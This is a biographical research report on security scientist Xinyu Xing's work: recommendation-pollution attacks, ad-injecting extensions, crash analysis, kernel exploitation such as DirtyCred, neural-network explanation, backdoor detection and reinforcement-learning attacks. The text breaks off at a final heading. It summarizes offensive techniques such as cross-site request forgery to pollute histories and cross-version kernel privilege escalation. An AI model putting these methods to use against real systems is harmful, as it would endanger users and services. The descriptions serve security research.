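# Xinyu Xing: a career from web and systems security to the security of AI

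## Education and doctoral research on manipulated web services

Xinyu Xing is an associate professor of computer science at Northwestern University who works on the security of operating systems and artificial intelligence. Xing earned a doctorate at the Georgia Institute of Technology and held a post at Pennsylvania State University before joining Northwestern. The *Xinyu Xing* page on the bibliography site csauthors.net lists at least 113 papers from 2009 to 2025. The earliest are about wireless networks and websites, while Xing is now better known for later work on operating systems and AI.

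This report uses several terms from that later work. A vulnerability is a software flaw that an attacker could use to make the software misbehave. An exploit is a working demonstration that an attacker can gain something from a vulnerability, such as control of a machine. The kernel is the core of an operating system, which controls the hardware and every other program. Fuzzing tests a program by feeding it many generated inputs and watching for crashes. A deep neural network is a model with many layers of adjustable numbers. It learns from examples, and its decisions are hard to explain by examining its parts.

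Xing earned a bachelor's degree at Beihang University in Beijing and a master's at the University of Colorado Boulder, according to ScholarLink's *Dr. Xinyu Xing*, a third-party profile. Georgia Tech's *PhD Defense by Xinyu Xing* (2015) gives the title of the doctoral thesis as "Mitigating Information Manipulation" and the defense date as August 17, 2015. Xing was advised by Wenke Lee of Georgia Tech and co-advised by Nick Feamster, who had moved from Georgia Tech to Princeton by then.

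### Video chat at Colorado

In 2010, some users of Chatroulette, a website that paired strangers at random for video chat, were exposing themselves on camera, often to minors. Xing, Liang and colleagues (2011) estimated in *SafeVchat* that minors made up 20 to 30 percent of users on a typical Saturday night. The team included Richard Han, Qin Lv and Shivakant Mishra at Colorado, with others at McGill and Ohio State. Chatroulette's founder, Andrey Ternovskiy, gave them screenshots from 20,000 users.

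When PicBlock, an existing commercial pornography filter, was tested on a sample of 1,000 of these users, only about a quarter of the people it flagged were misbehaving (a precision of 0.253), and it caught 39 percent of those who were (its recall). Webcam lighting varies a great deal, and a yellowish sofa can look like skin. People who expose themselves usually hide their faces, so SafeVchat treats a visible face as evidence that a user is not misbehaving. It runs separate detectors for the face, eyes, nose, mouth and upper body, and estimates how much skin other than the face appears in the parts of the picture that move from one screenshot to the next.

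To combine the detectors, Xing and colleagues used Dempster–Shafer theory, a method of pooling evidence in which a piece of evidence can support a conclusion in part and leave the rest of its weight uncommitted. In their worked example, the face detector is right 95 percent of the time when it reports a face. A reported face then puts 0.95 on "normal user" and leaves 0.05 uncommitted; it never counts toward "misbehaving". The skin detector gives 0.87 for normal and 0.13 for misbehaving. The rule multiplies the weights pair by pair, discards the one contradictory pair (0.95 × 0.13) and rescales the remainder. The belief that the user is normal becomes

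$$\frac{0.95\times 0.87+0.05\times 0.87}{1-0.95\times 0.13}=\frac{0.87}{0.8765}\approx 0.993.$$

On the test data, precision for misbehaving users stayed near 0.7 while recall ranged from 0.5 to 1.0. Roughly three in ten flagged users were therefore innocent, but this mattered less because the design sent flagged users to paid human reviewers. Speed was a harder constraint. Processing each user took 878 milliseconds, so checking the 30,000 or so people online at once, one after another, would have taken more than seven hours. *Multi-modal Fusion for Flasher Detection in a Mobile Video Chat Application* (2014) also reports that earlier image-based classifiers for video chat, such as this one, performed badly on mobile data.

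SafeVchat is an early case of Xing applying machine learning to a safety problem. Its skin detector used logistic regression, a simple, standard statistical model with a few coefficients.

### Pollution attacks on personalized services

At Georgia Tech, Xing turned to services that learn from their users' behavior, and to what happens when someone else supplies that behavior. The main result was the paper *Take This Personally*, which he published at the USENIX Security conference in 2013 with Wei Meng, Dan Doozan, Feamster and Lee at Georgia Tech and Alex Snoeren at the University of California, San Diego.

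Personalized services choose what to show a user partly from a record of what that user did before. YouTube suggests videos that people with similar viewing histories enjoyed, Google reorders search results based on past searches, and Amazon recommends products related to those a customer recently looked at. Users see only a short list from an enormous catalog, so a place on the list is worth money.

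The attacker first works out roughly how a service turns a user's history into recommendations, then picks a small set of views or searches (the "seed") that would push the service toward recommending the item the attacker wants to promote. Finally, the attacker inserts those actions into the victim's history. For this last step, Xing and colleagues used cross-site request forgery, a well-known technique in which a web page makes a visitor's browser send requests to another site, which treats them as the visitor's own. The victim only has to visit a page the attacker controls. The attack doesn't require a flaw in the browser, and neither the user nor the service notices anything wrong.

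The measured success rates varied widely:

| Service and type of history | Targets | Success on accounts with no history | Success on real users' accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube, watch history | 100 established channels | 100% | 64% of 22 volunteers |
| Google, recent searches | 2,136 web pages | 34% | 97% of attacks that had worked before |
| Google, long-term search history | 15,979 web pages | 6% | 78% of attacks that had worked before |
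| Amazon, recent views and searches | 3,200 best-selling products | about 78% | not tested |

The perfect score on YouTube comes from tests on empty accounts, the easiest possible setting, where nothing competed for the two places YouTube reserved for personalized suggestions. Even so, the attack worked for a channel the team had created, which had two three-minute videos with fewer than 70 views each. One of those videos was the top suggestion in 80 of 114 test viewings. The attack was less effective on real accounts, and longer watch histories generally reduced its success, though it still worked nearly 80 percent of the time on one account with almost 3,500 past viewings.

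Google's short-term personalization was much easier to manipulate than its long-term personalization. Short-term personalization draws on the last few searches, so someone who looks up "inexpensive furniture" and then "maternity clothes" will see results that lean toward inexpensive maternity clothes. An attack on this mechanism raised 44 percent of target pages that were already on the first page of results, and brought 28 percent of those on the second or third page up to the first. Most pages rose only one or two places, and the effect lasted at most ten minutes or four searches. Long-term personalization draws on the whole search history. Only 17 percent of first-page targets rose and stayed up through 20 further searches, and under 1 percent of lower-ranked pages reached the first page. These long-term figures are generous because the team tried up to 25 sets of search terms per page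 and kept the best. Successful long-term attacks tended to last, and 72 of 100 promoted pages sampled kept their position after 60 more unrelated searches.

Amazon's recommendations depended on recent activity stored in the browser, so the team saw no need to use volunteers' accounts. The attack worked well in most product categories but failed in a few. Its success rate for gift cards was 5 percent, because searches for them kept returning Amazon's own cards. In a separate test on 3,000 randomly chosen products, the attack was less effective for more obscure products, because Amazon had few purchases linking them to other items.

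A service can block forged requests by accepting only those that carry a secret token it issued, which another site cannot forge. Xing and colleagues pointed out that this would also block the data services collect to learn from what people do on other sites. For YouTube, they suggested a narrower defense. The site recorded a viewing through two signals, one at the start and one confirming a long watch, so it could ignore any pair that arrived much closer together than the length of the video. An attacker could get around this by spacing out the signals or by using a very short video as the seed.

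The authors acknowledged that their particular attacks were fragile and their experiments modest in scale. The forgery technique was old, and each company could easily block it. The choice of target has more lasting importance, because anyone who can fake the behavior a system learns from can steer the system, and closing one channel for fakes leaves the others open. Xing organized the doctorate around this idea. In the abstract accompanying Georgia Tech's *Ph.D. Proposal by Xinyu Xing* (2014), Xing sorted existing attacks on "intelligent systems" into those that tamper with a system's output and those that exploit its algorithm, and proposed a new class that exploits its input data. The working title was then "Exploiting and Protecting Intelligent Systems".

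The final title came closer to the language of a grant for a Georgia Tech project on "information manipulation", which ran from 2012 to 2015. CPS-VO's *EAGER*, a project summary on a research-community site, defines the term as the distortion of information to influence opinion, thought or action. Its examples range from poisoned search results and bogus reviews to personalized search and biased news. Grantome, a database of research grants, lists $250,000 in funding and five participating doctoral students. The pollution paper acknowledges the same grant.

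### Search results and browser extensions

The proposal included defenses as well as attacks. One was PrivClass, a framework that would let users of text-classification tools share results while leaking little of their data. Another was Bobble, a Chrome extension that shows people how their Google results differ from everyone else's. Xing, Meng and colleagues, the same team that worked on the pollution attacks, described Bobble in the 2014 paper *Exposing Inconsistent Web Search Results with Bobble*.

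When a Bobble user searched, the extension passed the query to a central server, and other computers around the world repeated it without signing in to Google. The network had more than 300 of these computers. Bobble used the results from one within 50 kilometers of the user to estimate what the user would have seen without a personal history. Between January and October 2012, the team collected 76,307 usable queries, almost 98 percent of which returned different results somewhere else in the world. Personal history had a smaller effect than location, changing the results for 64 percent of queries by signed-in users. Chance variation was far too small to explain these differences, since repeating a query on the same computer changed the results only about 1 percent of the time.

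The 98 percent figure is less dramatic than it sounds, because a query counted as inconsistent if even one distant location, anywhere in the world, returned a different first page. It is more significant that for 31 percent of queries, a result in the top three somewhere else was missing from the user's local results. Xing and colleagues also compared their data with a study by Hannak and others, who had found that personalization changed 11.7 percent of results. A similar method applied to Bobble's data gave 28.6 percent. Xing and colleagues plausibly attribute the difference to the kinds of searches in each study. Hannak's group had paid people to type in a fixed list of terms, whereas Bobble's users were searching for things they cared about, which were more likely to be related to their histories.

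Bobble worked better as a tool for measuring differences in search results than as a defense. The proposal presents it as a way to alert users to results that an adversary may have manipulated, but if nearly every search differs from place to place for innocent reasons, a difference alone is weak evidence of an attack.

The last of the promised defenses was Expector, a tool for finding browser extensions that insert advertisements into the pages people visit. *Understanding Malvertising Through Ad-Injecting Browser Extensions* (Xing, Meng and colleagues, 2015) is based on this tool. Malvertising is the use of advertisements to spread malicious software. Besides Meng and Lee, Xing's coauthors included Byoungyoung Lee at Georgia Tech, Roberto Perdisci at the University of Georgia, and researchers at Facebook and Amazon.

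Expector loads a web page with and without an extension and compares the two versions. It then clicks on whatever the extension added and tracks where the click leads, because a click on an advertisement normally passes through several intermediaries before reaching its destination. Some extensions waited a while after installation before showing advertisements, so the team set the computer's clock back, installed the extension, and then restored the correct date.

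Expector flagged 303 of the roughly 18,000 extensions in the Chrome store in March 2014, and a manual check confirmed 292. Of these, 56 delivered advertisements that led to malicious software, and together they had 602,417 users. Three extensions that hijacked every mouse click on a page accounted for about two-thirds of those users. On the thousand most popular websites, the team found no malicious advertisements among the sites' own, while about 4 percent of the injected ones were malicious.

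It is harder to establish whether people downloaded the software. Xing and colleagues had a month of domain lookups from around 20 million machines at an internet provider. Among machines that contacted one of the malicious advertising networks, between 0.6 and 47 percent also contacted a matching malware site on the same day, depending on the network. The high figures were for extensions that hijacked clicks. A lookup does not prove that software was installed, and the researchers did not claim cause and effect, but one episode suggests a causal link. When Google removed several popular extensions on May 20, 2014, traffic to one of the associated malware sites fell almost to nothing.

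The Chrome store accounted for only a small part of ad injection. *Ad Injection at Scale*, a study posted on Google's research site, identified 50,870 ad-injecting Chrome extensions and 34,407 Windows programs. It found ad injection on more than 5 percent of the IP addresses that visited Google each day.

Nearly everything Xing published as a doctoral student was on this kind of web security. In 2016, the year after the thesis, Xing began publishing on operating systems and neural networks, with a paper on tracing memory errors from the data a crashed program leaves behind and several on making neural networks harder to fool.

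## Penn State: crash analysis, kernel security and explaining neural networks

After defending the thesis in August 2015, Xing joined the College of Information Sciences and Technology at Pennsylvania State University. Xing had left by 2022, when Northwestern Engineering's *Exploiting Security Vulnerabilities* listed Xing, an associate professor, among Northwestern's recent appointments.

At Penn State, Xing worked mainly on two subjects, software flaws and the crashes they cause, and neural networks. Xing's early collaborators on crashes and flaws were Peng Liu, a Penn State professor, and two younger researchers, Jun Xu and Dongliang Mu. By 2018 Xu also had a post at the Stevens Institute of Technology, and Mu was affiliated with Nanjing University. Xing's work on neural networks was mostly with Wenbo Guo, a doctoral student.

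### Working backward from a crash

When a program crashes, the operating system can save a "core dump", a snapshot of the program's memory at that moment. A core dump is a poor guide to memory corruption, an important kind of flaw in which a program writes data where it shouldn't. The program may run for some time before the damage makes it crash, and the flaw may also damage the records a debugger relies on, such as the list of which function called which.

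*CREDAL* (Xu, Mu and colleagues, 2016) uses the program's source code to interpret a damaged snapshot. It finds the point of the crash, restores as much of the list of function calls as it can, and identifies the variables that hold corrupted data. It then highlights the code that could have corrupted them. The team tested it on 80 crashes from 73 known vulnerabilities.

A snapshot still shows only the program's final state. The next paper, *Postmortem Program Analysis with Hardware-Enhanced Post-Crash Artifacts* (2017), used newer processors that can log which instructions a program ran. The log leaves out the data those instructions handled, so the team's tool, POMP, recovers the data by running the instructions in reverse from the final state. If a memory cell holds 12 at the crash and the last instruction added 5 to it, the cell held 7 before. An instruction that sets a cell to zero destroys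 the old value, so POMP has to infer that value from other instructions that used it.

The hardest part is determining whether two instructions accessed the same memory address. If an instruction wrote to an unknown address, it might have overwritten any of the values already recovered. POMP tests whether assuming that two addresses match, or that they differ, leads to a contradiction. Once it has the data, it traces the bad value back from the crash to the instructions that produced it. The team tested POMP on crashes from 31 vulnerabilities.

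*DEEPVSA* (Guo, Mu and colleagues, 2019) uses a neural network to help determine whether two instructions used the same memory address. An established technique, value-set analysis, estimates which addresses each instruction could have used, but it requires a record of how the program reached that instruction, and the log of a crashed program is often incomplete. The network predicts from the machine code which region of memory an instruction used. Two instructions that used different regions can't have touched the same address, so the analysis can rule out many pairs that it would otherwise leave open. On crashes from 40 vulnerabilities, the network improved the older analysis and almost never marked two addresses as different when they were the same. Avoiding that error matters more than ruling out more pairs, because one wrong exclusion could lead an analyst to the wrong instruction.

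Xing's kernel work began with *FUZE* (2018), by Wu, Chen and colleagues, a tool that helps an analyst turn a known kernel flaw into an exploit. It handles "use-after-free" flaws, in which the kernel keeps using memory it has already released, and was tested on 15 of them in Linux. Yueqi Chen continued to work with Xing, including on a 2024 paper with Mu about the exploitability of kernel bugs. The same line of research led to DirtyCred, a kernel attack from Xing's time at Northwestern.

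### LEMNA: explaining one decision at a time

By 2018 researchers had trained neural networks to detect malware and reverse-engineer compiled programs, often with accuracy above 98 percent. Security staff were slow to adopt them because the output didn't include an explanation. When a network flagged a file, an analyst couldn't tell whether the result was well founded or lucky, and a developer who found a mistake didn't know what to fix. *LEMNA* (Guo, Mu and colleagues, 2018) presented an explanation method for these security uses, a technique that estimates which parts of an input led to a model's output. The team also included Xu and Xing, along with Gang Wang of Virginia Tech and Purui Su of the Chinese Academy of Sciences.

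The best-known method at the time was LIME, which works on any model without access to its internals. To explain a model's output for one input, LIME makes many copies of that input with random parts blanked out and records the model's output for each copy. It then fits a simple linear formula to those results, with one weight per feature, and the features with the largest weights are the explanation. The formula only has to be accurate near that input, not for the whole network.

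Guo and colleagues objected to two of LIME's assumptions. LIME treats the model as linear near the input, which is often false for a complex network. It also treats features as independent, although the meaning of a byte of machine code depends on the bytes around it. A viewer can still understand an explanation that highlights slightly the wrong pixels in a photograph, but one wrong byte can change the meaning of an instruction.

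LEMNA replaces the single linear formula with a mixture of several, and adds a constraint called the fused lasso:

$$y=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\pi_k(\beta_k x+\epsilon_k)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\sum_{j=2}^{M}\lVert\beta_{kj}-\beta_{k(j-1)}\rVert\le S\ \text{ for every } k.$$

Here *x* is the list of *M* features, *y* is the model's output and *K* is the number of linear formulas. Each formula has its own weights β, share π of the mixture and random error ε. The mixture lets LEMNA follow a curved boundary. The constraint keeps the sum of the differences between neighboring features' weights below a limit *S*, so neighbors get similar weights and important features tend to show up in groups. To fit the mixture, LEMNA alternates between assigning each altered copy to one of the formulas and recalculating the formulas from their assigned copies. It then takes the formula that best matches the model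 near the original input and ranks the features by that formula's weights.

One of the paper's examples is the byte sequence `90 90 90 90 83 ec 4c`. The network correctly assigned a probability of 0.99 to a function starting at `83`. The byte `90` is an instruction that does nothing, and compilers often insert it as padding before a function. An example with invented numbers shows how the method would handle such a case. In this example, the network's output is 0.9 with all four padding bytes, 0.5 with three, and 0.1 with two or fewer. The best single straight line through these five points rises by 0.2 per padding byte. It gives 0.74 for the original input, which is too low, and −0.06 for no padding, which is impossible for a probability. Two lines fit perfectly, a flat one up to two bytes and a steep one after that. The steep line applies to the original input and rises by 0.4 per byte,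 so the single line understates the importance of the padding by half.

The fused lasso then evens out how that importance is divided among neighboring bytes. With a limited number of random copies, the fit might produce weights of 0.7, 0.1, 0.6 and 0.2 for the four padding bytes. The differences between neighbors add up to 1.5. If *S* limits that sum to 0.1, the weights must be nearly equal, about 0.4 each, and the analyst sees a run of padding instead of two stray bytes.

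#### Tests on machine code and PDF files

The team tested LEMNA on two kinds of classifier. The first is a recurrent network, which reads its input as a sequence, and it finds where functions start in compiled code. The team trained four versions of it on 2,200 programs, one version for each level of compiler optimization. The second is a simpler network that detects malicious PDF files from 135 features, such as the number of JavaScript elements. The team trained it on about 10,000 files, half of them malicious.

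LEMNA's approximation was much closer to the real classifiers than LIME's. For function starts, its typical (root mean square) error was between 0.010 and 0.020, against 0.153 to 0.178 for LIME. For PDF files, LEMNA's error was 0.026 and LIME's was 0.118. This comparison somewhat overstates LEMNA's advantage, because a mixture of six formulas should fit better than one, but the explanation an analyst sees comes from only one of the six.

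The other tests bear more directly on the explanations. Guo and colleagues altered inputs according to the features LEMNA had picked and counted how often the classifier still gave the original answer:

- When they blanked the top five of up to 200 bytes, the function-start classifiers kept their answer at most 25 percent of the time.
- When they copied the top five features of one PDF file into a file of the opposite class, the second file took on the first one's label 75 percent of the time.
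- When they kept only the top five features and randomized the rest, the original answer survived 85 to 90 percent of the time.

LIME did worse on all three tests, and on PDF files it did no better than choosing features at random. LIME and random choice were the only baselines. The team left out methods that look inside the network, on the grounds that analysts often work with models whose internals they can't see. Because the order of features in the PDF data means little, the team set *S* to 10,000 for that test, which in practice switches off the fused lasso. The PDF results are therefore evidence only for the mixture.

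The explanations also helped researchers check what the networks had learned. Some matched rules that specialists already used, such as the standard pair of instructions that opens many functions. Others pointed to patterns specific to a single utility function, too narrow to be worth writing down as rules. One function start that a network missed came after a jump instruction that normally appears in the middle of functions.

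The team used such findings to repair the classifiers. For each mistake, they made a few new training examples with the misleading features replaced by random values, and retrained the network. In the PDF classifier, missed malware fell from 28 files to 10 and false alarms from 13 to 5. In the function-start classifier at the highest optimization level, misses fell from 83 to 15, but false alarms only from 41 to 39. The team seems to have made the new examples from mistakes on the same test files they used to measure the improvement, so the gain on fresh files could be smaller.

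An attacker could also use LEMNA to look for a classifier's weak points. The authors compared LEMNA to fuzzing, which attackers also use but which has helped the software industry find flaws before release.

### Later comparisons

The main challenge came from a group at two German universities. Warnecke, Arp and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods for Deep Learning in Security*, a paper published at a European security conference in 2020, compared six methods on four security systems, including a rebuilt version of LEMNA's PDF classifier. Three of the methods, LIME, LEMNA and SHAP (a relative of LIME based on game theory), treat the network as a closed box. The other three calculate explanations from its internals. Averaged over the four systems, the results were:

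| Method | Looks inside the network | Score left after removing top features (lower is better) | Sparsity (higher is better) | Agreement between repeated runs | Time per explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | no | 0.582 | 0.772 | 0.353 | 0.21 s |
| LEMNA | no | 0.702 | 0.612 | 0.289 | 180 s |
| SHAP | no | 0.823 | 0.757 | 0.279 | 4.8 s |
| Gradients | yes | 0.600 | 0.867 | 1.000 | 0.005 s |
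| Integrated Gradients | yes | 0.431 | 0.886 | 1.000 | 0.3 s |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | yes | 0.454 | 0.873 | 1.000 | 0.05 s |

Sparsity measures how few features an explanation marks as important. For one malicious Android app, layer-wise relevance propagation marked 14 features and LEMNA marked 2,048, too many for an analyst to check. Warnecke and colleagues put LEMNA in the lowest category on all six criteria, which also included resistance to attack and whether a method can explain every input. They recommended Integrated Gradients or layer-wise relevance propagation when the network is available, and LIME when it isn't.

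Two of the results contradict LEMNA's own tests. On the PDF classifier, removing LIME's top features did more damage (0.257) than removing LEMNA's (0.405). LIME also did better on a recurrent network that detects vulnerabilities in source code (0.571 against 0.764), although LEMNA was designed for sequences such as code.

Some of the gap could come from the reimplementation, since Warnecke and colleagues' version of LEMNA used three linear formulas and the original used six. That seems unlikely to explain all of it, because the original authors had found that going from six to four made almost no difference, though they reported this only for function starts. The criticism that LEMNA ignores the network's internals is harder to answer. A company that builds its own malware detector can inspect the whole network, and LEMNA leaves that information unused. The case for LEMNA is strongest for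 outside auditors and people who use someone else's model.

All three closed-box methods are unstable because each depends on randomly altered copies of the input. With LEMNA, two explanations of the same PDF file shared only about 30 percent of their ten most important features, so an analyst who ran it twice could reach different conclusions.

LEMNA did better in some respects in more recent tests. *A Self-Explainable Deep Architecture for Security Applications* (Shreekumar, Syu and colleagues, 2026) compared it with other methods on three datasets, where it gave the sparsest explanations of any method and was more stable than LIME on each one. On PDF files, the overlap between two runs was still only 0.381, against 0.116 for LIME. The researchers judged LEMNA's explanations generally less faithful to the model than those of their own system, XSEC. LEMNA was also much slower, taking 2,297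 seconds to explain the PDF test files, while LIME took 194 and XSEC about 3. The researchers had an interest in promoting XSEC, but that cannot explain so large a difference in speed.

XSEC takes a different approach, in which the classifier produces its explanation as part of its decision, so the explanation doesn't have to be approximated afterward. *Extending XReason* (2025) instead uses formal proof to compute minimal sets of features that account for a prediction. On network-intrusion data, it found that the rankings from LIME and SHAP correlated only weakly with these sets, averaging 0.18 and 0.14. LIME and SHAP are still in common use. *eDySec* (2026), a detector of malicious Python packages, relies on both and cites their wide adoption as a reason. LEMNA now appears mostly as a baseline for newer methods.

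### Attacks on neural networks

Xing began researching the security of machine learning before LEMNA. An attacker can often make a network misclassify an input by changing it slightly, for example so that malware passes as harmless. Wang, Guo and colleagues proposed defenses in *Learning Adversary-Resistant Deep Neural Networks* (2016) and *Adversary Resistant Deep Neural Networks with an Application to Malware Detection* (2017). The 2017 method blanks out randomly selected features each time the network runs, so an attacker can't know which changes will affect the output.

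Two years after the first of these papers, Guo and colleagues grouped the 2016 defense with others that obscure a network's input. They wrote that such techniques had not been widely adopted, possibly because they tend to reduce accuracy.

*TABOR* (2019), by Guo, Wang and colleagues, dealt with a different threat, hidden backdoors. Someone who trains a network can plant a backdoor in it, so that it behaves normally until an input contains a particular trigger, such as a small square in the corner of an image. TABOR searches for a pattern that would push many different images into the same wrong class. Ordinary networks also have patterns that fool them, so a search can return one of these instead of a planted trigger. To reduce such errors, TABOR favors patterns that look like something a person would plant and uses ideas from explanation methods to discard false finds.

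In *Adversarial Policy Training against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Wu, Guo and colleagues used explanation to attack agents trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards an agent for the results of its actions. In a two-player game, an attacker can train an opponent solely to make the victim play badly, without tampering with the victim. The team used an explanation method to estimate when the victim's actions depended on its opponent's, and concentrated the training on those moments. The resulting opponents beat their victims more often than those trained with earlier methods. At Northwestern, Xing returned to explaining such agents with StateMask, a method for finding the steps that decide a game.

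Guo coauthored all of these papers. He came to Penn State with a master's degree from Shanghai Jiao Tong University and held an IBM doctoral fellowship from 2020 to 2022, according to UCSB's *Wenbo Guo*. His own page lists an outstanding paper award from the 2018 CCS conference, where he presented LEMNA. After his doctorate with Xing, he became a postdoctoral researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, under Dawn Song, who had coauthored *DEEPVSA* and *TABOR*. He is now an assistant professor at the University of California, Santa Barbara, where he studies AI agents and using language models to reason about code. He is also part of Virtue AI, a startup that works on the security of advanced AI.

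## Northwestern: the research group, its students and work on AI agents and language models

Xing joined Northwestern's computer science department as an associate professor in 2021, according to Northwestern Engineering's *Northwestern CS Welcomes New Tenure-Track and Teaching-Track Faculty*. He had been an assistant professor at Penn State, where his honors included a National Science Foundation CAREER award and an Amazon research award.

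The group continued to work on both of Xing's main subjects. Among its doctoral students, Zhenpeng Lin and Yuhang Wu worked on the kernel, and Jiahao Yu worked mostly on machine learning with Zelei Cheng and Xian Wu.

### Hacking contests and DirtyCred

In 2022, Xing, Lin and Yueqi Chen entered Pwn2Own, a contest in Vancouver that pays for working exploits of unpatched vulnerabilities. Chen had been a visiting scholar in Xing's group and was by then an assistant professor at the University of Colorado Boulder. They targeted Ubuntu Desktop, a widely used operating system built on the Linux kernel. Northwestern Engineering reported that their exploit worked on the first of three permitted attempts and won $40,000. The exploit relied on a use-after-free flaw, the kind FUZE had dealt with four years earlier.

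That summer, Xing supervised a group of students and research staff at DEF CON 30 in Las Vegas. They joined three other groups to compete as Straw Hat in a "capture the flag" contest, where teams break into deliberately vulnerable programs to steal hidden data from each other. Straw Hat qualified in eighth place and finished seventh after 72 hours.

Lin, Wu and Xing also presented DirtyCred, a general technique for gaining higher privileges on a Linux system, at the Black Hat conference in Las Vegas. An exploit often depends on details of one kernel version and one type of processor, so an attacker has to rework it for each new target, which gives defenders some protection. According to Xing, DirtyCred removed much of this work because one exploit could run on different kernel versions and processor types. Attackers could also combine the technique with different vulnerabilities, so fixing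 one vulnerability did not stop them from using it with another. It also worked from inside containers, which are supposed to isolate programs from the rest of the machine. The team later demonstrated it with an eight-year-old kernel vulnerability. Xing said the technique posed "a great challenge to the existing kernel defense architecture".

UChicago CS's *Toward Autonomous Cybersecurity Systems*, a notice for an April 2026 talk, describes Xing as a co-founder of two companies, Sec3 and B3YOND. Sec3 audits smart contracts, programs that run on a blockchain and often control money. The Block's *Blockchain security firm Sec3 raises $10 million in seed funding* reports that Multicoin Capital led the round and that Sec3's customers were projects on the Solana blockchain. It names another co-founder, Chris Wang, as the company's president.

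### StateMask: finding the steps that decide a game

LEMNA explained one decision at a time. An agent trained by reinforcement learning may make hundreds of decisions before it wins or loses a game, and a developer can't tell from an explanation of one move whether that move mattered. In *StateMask*, Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2023) looked for the steps that decided the result. Their coauthors included Yu, Xing and Wenbo Guo, who was then at Purdue University.

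Some earlier methods relied on the agent's running estimate of how well it was doing. These estimates are often similar from one step to the next, so they don't separate important steps from trivial ones. EDGE, a 2021 method by Guo, Wu, Usmann Khan and Xing, fitted a statistical model to recorded games but worked poorly on long ones.

StateMask measures how important a moment is by making the agent act at random. In the video game Pong, a random move usually does no harm while the ball is flying toward the opponent, but one made just as the ball reaches the agent will probably lose the point.

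A second neural network, the mask, decides when to make these substitutions. At each step it either leaves the agent's action alone or "blinds" the agent by replacing the action with a random one. The agent itself doesn't change, and the team doesn't need access to its internals. The training objective is

$$\min_{\theta}\ \bigl|\eta_{\text{original}}-\eta_{\text{blinded}}(\theta)\bigr|\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}[m]\ge c.$$

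Here η is the agent's expected total reward and θ is the mask's adjustable numbers. The value of *m* is 1 when the mask blinds the agent and 0 when it doesn't, so *c* is the minimum share of steps the mask must blind. Without that minimum, the mask could get a perfect score by never blinding the agent. After training, the steps the mask is least likely to blind count as the most important.

A four-step rally with invented numbers shows how this works. The agent normally wins 90 percent of these rallies.

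| Step | What happens | Win rate if only this step is random |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The ball flies toward the opponent | 90% |
| 2 | The ball starts to come back | 80% |
| 3 | The ball reaches the agent's paddle | 20% |
| 4 | The ball flies toward the opponent again | 90% |

If three of the four steps must be blinded, blinding steps 1, 2 and 4 keeps the win rate highest, at about 80 percent. Any other combination includes step 3 and lowers the win rate to about 20 percent, so step 3 is the critical one.

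Cheng and colleagues tested StateMask on ten games, including Pong, Connect 4, StarCraft II and the Chinese card game DouDizhu. Blinding changed the agents' rewards by about 5 percent on average and by 15 percent at most. The team then made each agent act at random during the steps each method ranked highest. In every game, the steps StateMask chose affected the final reward more than those chosen by EDGE or by two methods based on the agent's own estimates.

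An attacker can also use this information. The team cut the Pong agent's win rate by 85 percentage points by disrupting the 10 percent of steps that StateMask ranked highest, compared with 63 points using EDGE. In Connect 4 and StarCraft II, StateMask's lead over the next best method was small enough to be due to chance.

Repairing agents was harder. Retraining them from the critical steps onward raised win rates by 0.5 to 2.4 points in the four games with the most detailed results. In a separate study, 41 people watched videos of a game with the critical steps highlighted. StateMask's choices were preferred to those of three rival methods by 71 percent of participants when the agent was nearly optimal and by 59 percent when the agent was weaker. This shows that the highlights matched people's intuitions, which can be wrong about an unfamiliar agent.

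StateMask can miss important steps that cancel each other out, such as a blunder followed by an excellent recovery. It also often needs a simulator, because forcing a real car or robot to act at random could be dangerous. The 2023 results are now mostly of historical interest, since each agent was trained for a single game, but the group kept developing the idea of restarting from a critical step.

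### RICE: resuming training from critical steps

StateMask's repair method sometimes made an agent worse. In *RICE*, Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2024) attributed this to overfitting. An agent that practices only from critical steps gets better in those few situations but worse in others. They also wanted to improve agents that had stopped exploring after learning a decent strategy, since retraining them from scratch can be very expensive.

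RICE therefore mixes two kinds of practice. In some runs, it lets the agent play, uses a mask to find the most critical step, and restarts there. The other runs start from the beginning as usual. In both kinds, RICE pays the agent a bonus for reaching unfamiliar situations:

$$R' = R+\lambda\,\lVert f(s)-\hat f(s)\rVert^{2}.$$

*R* is the ordinary reward and *s* is the situation the agent has just reached. The network *f* is fixed, and a second network, *f̂*, learns to predict its output. The prediction is poor in situations the agent has rarely visited, so the bonus is large there and shrinks as they become familiar. λ controls the size of the bonus.

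In the rally example, suppose the agent always returns the ball with the middle of its paddle and wins 90 percent of rallies. Returning it with the edge would win only 85 percent at first, but 95 percent after practice. An agent rewarded only for winning would drop the new shot after a few tries. A bonus of 0.10 raises the new shot's value from 0.85 to 0.95, so the agent keeps practicing it. By the time the bonus has faded, the new shot wins more often than the old one. Starting some rallies at step 3 gives the agent more practice with the shot, while the full rallies keep it from forgetting the rest of the game.

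The team tested RICE on four simulated robots and four applications. The applications were a cryptocurrency mining strategy, the defense of a computer network, driving, and altering malware to test whether a detector still recognizes it. The table gives the average scores for the applications, where higher is better:

| Task | Before | Ordinary further training | StateMask's restarts | RICE with random restart points | RICE |
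|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cryptocurrency mining | 14.36 | 14.93 | 14.53 | 15.09 | 16.56 |
| Network defense | −23.64 | −23.58 | −26.98 | −25.94 | −20.02 |
| Driving | 10.30 | 13.37 | 7.62 | 11.72 | 17.03 |
| Malware detector evasion | 42.20 | 49.33 | 50.13 | 48.60 | 57.53 |

RICE had the best average on all eight tasks. In driving and network defense, StateMask's restarts left the agent worse than before, which supports the team's diagnosis. Tests with different mixtures of starting points also support it. Agents did worst when all or none of their runs started at a critical step, and best when a quarter or half did.

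The choice of restart step made a clear difference in the four applications, but on three of the four robots RICE's restart points beat random ones by less than half a percent. RICE also used a simpler version of the mask, which took about 17 percent less time to train. Final scores were almost the same with the original StateMask network, so the improvement over StateMask came from the mixed starting points and the bonus.

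RICE doesn't help much if the original agent has explored too little of the task, because none of its past runs contains a useful place to restart. It can also choose a crucial step that the agent has already mastered. These 2024 experiments, like StateMask's, used specialized agents in simulators. The group's next version of the idea was for much more general systems.

### GPO: critical steps in written reasoning

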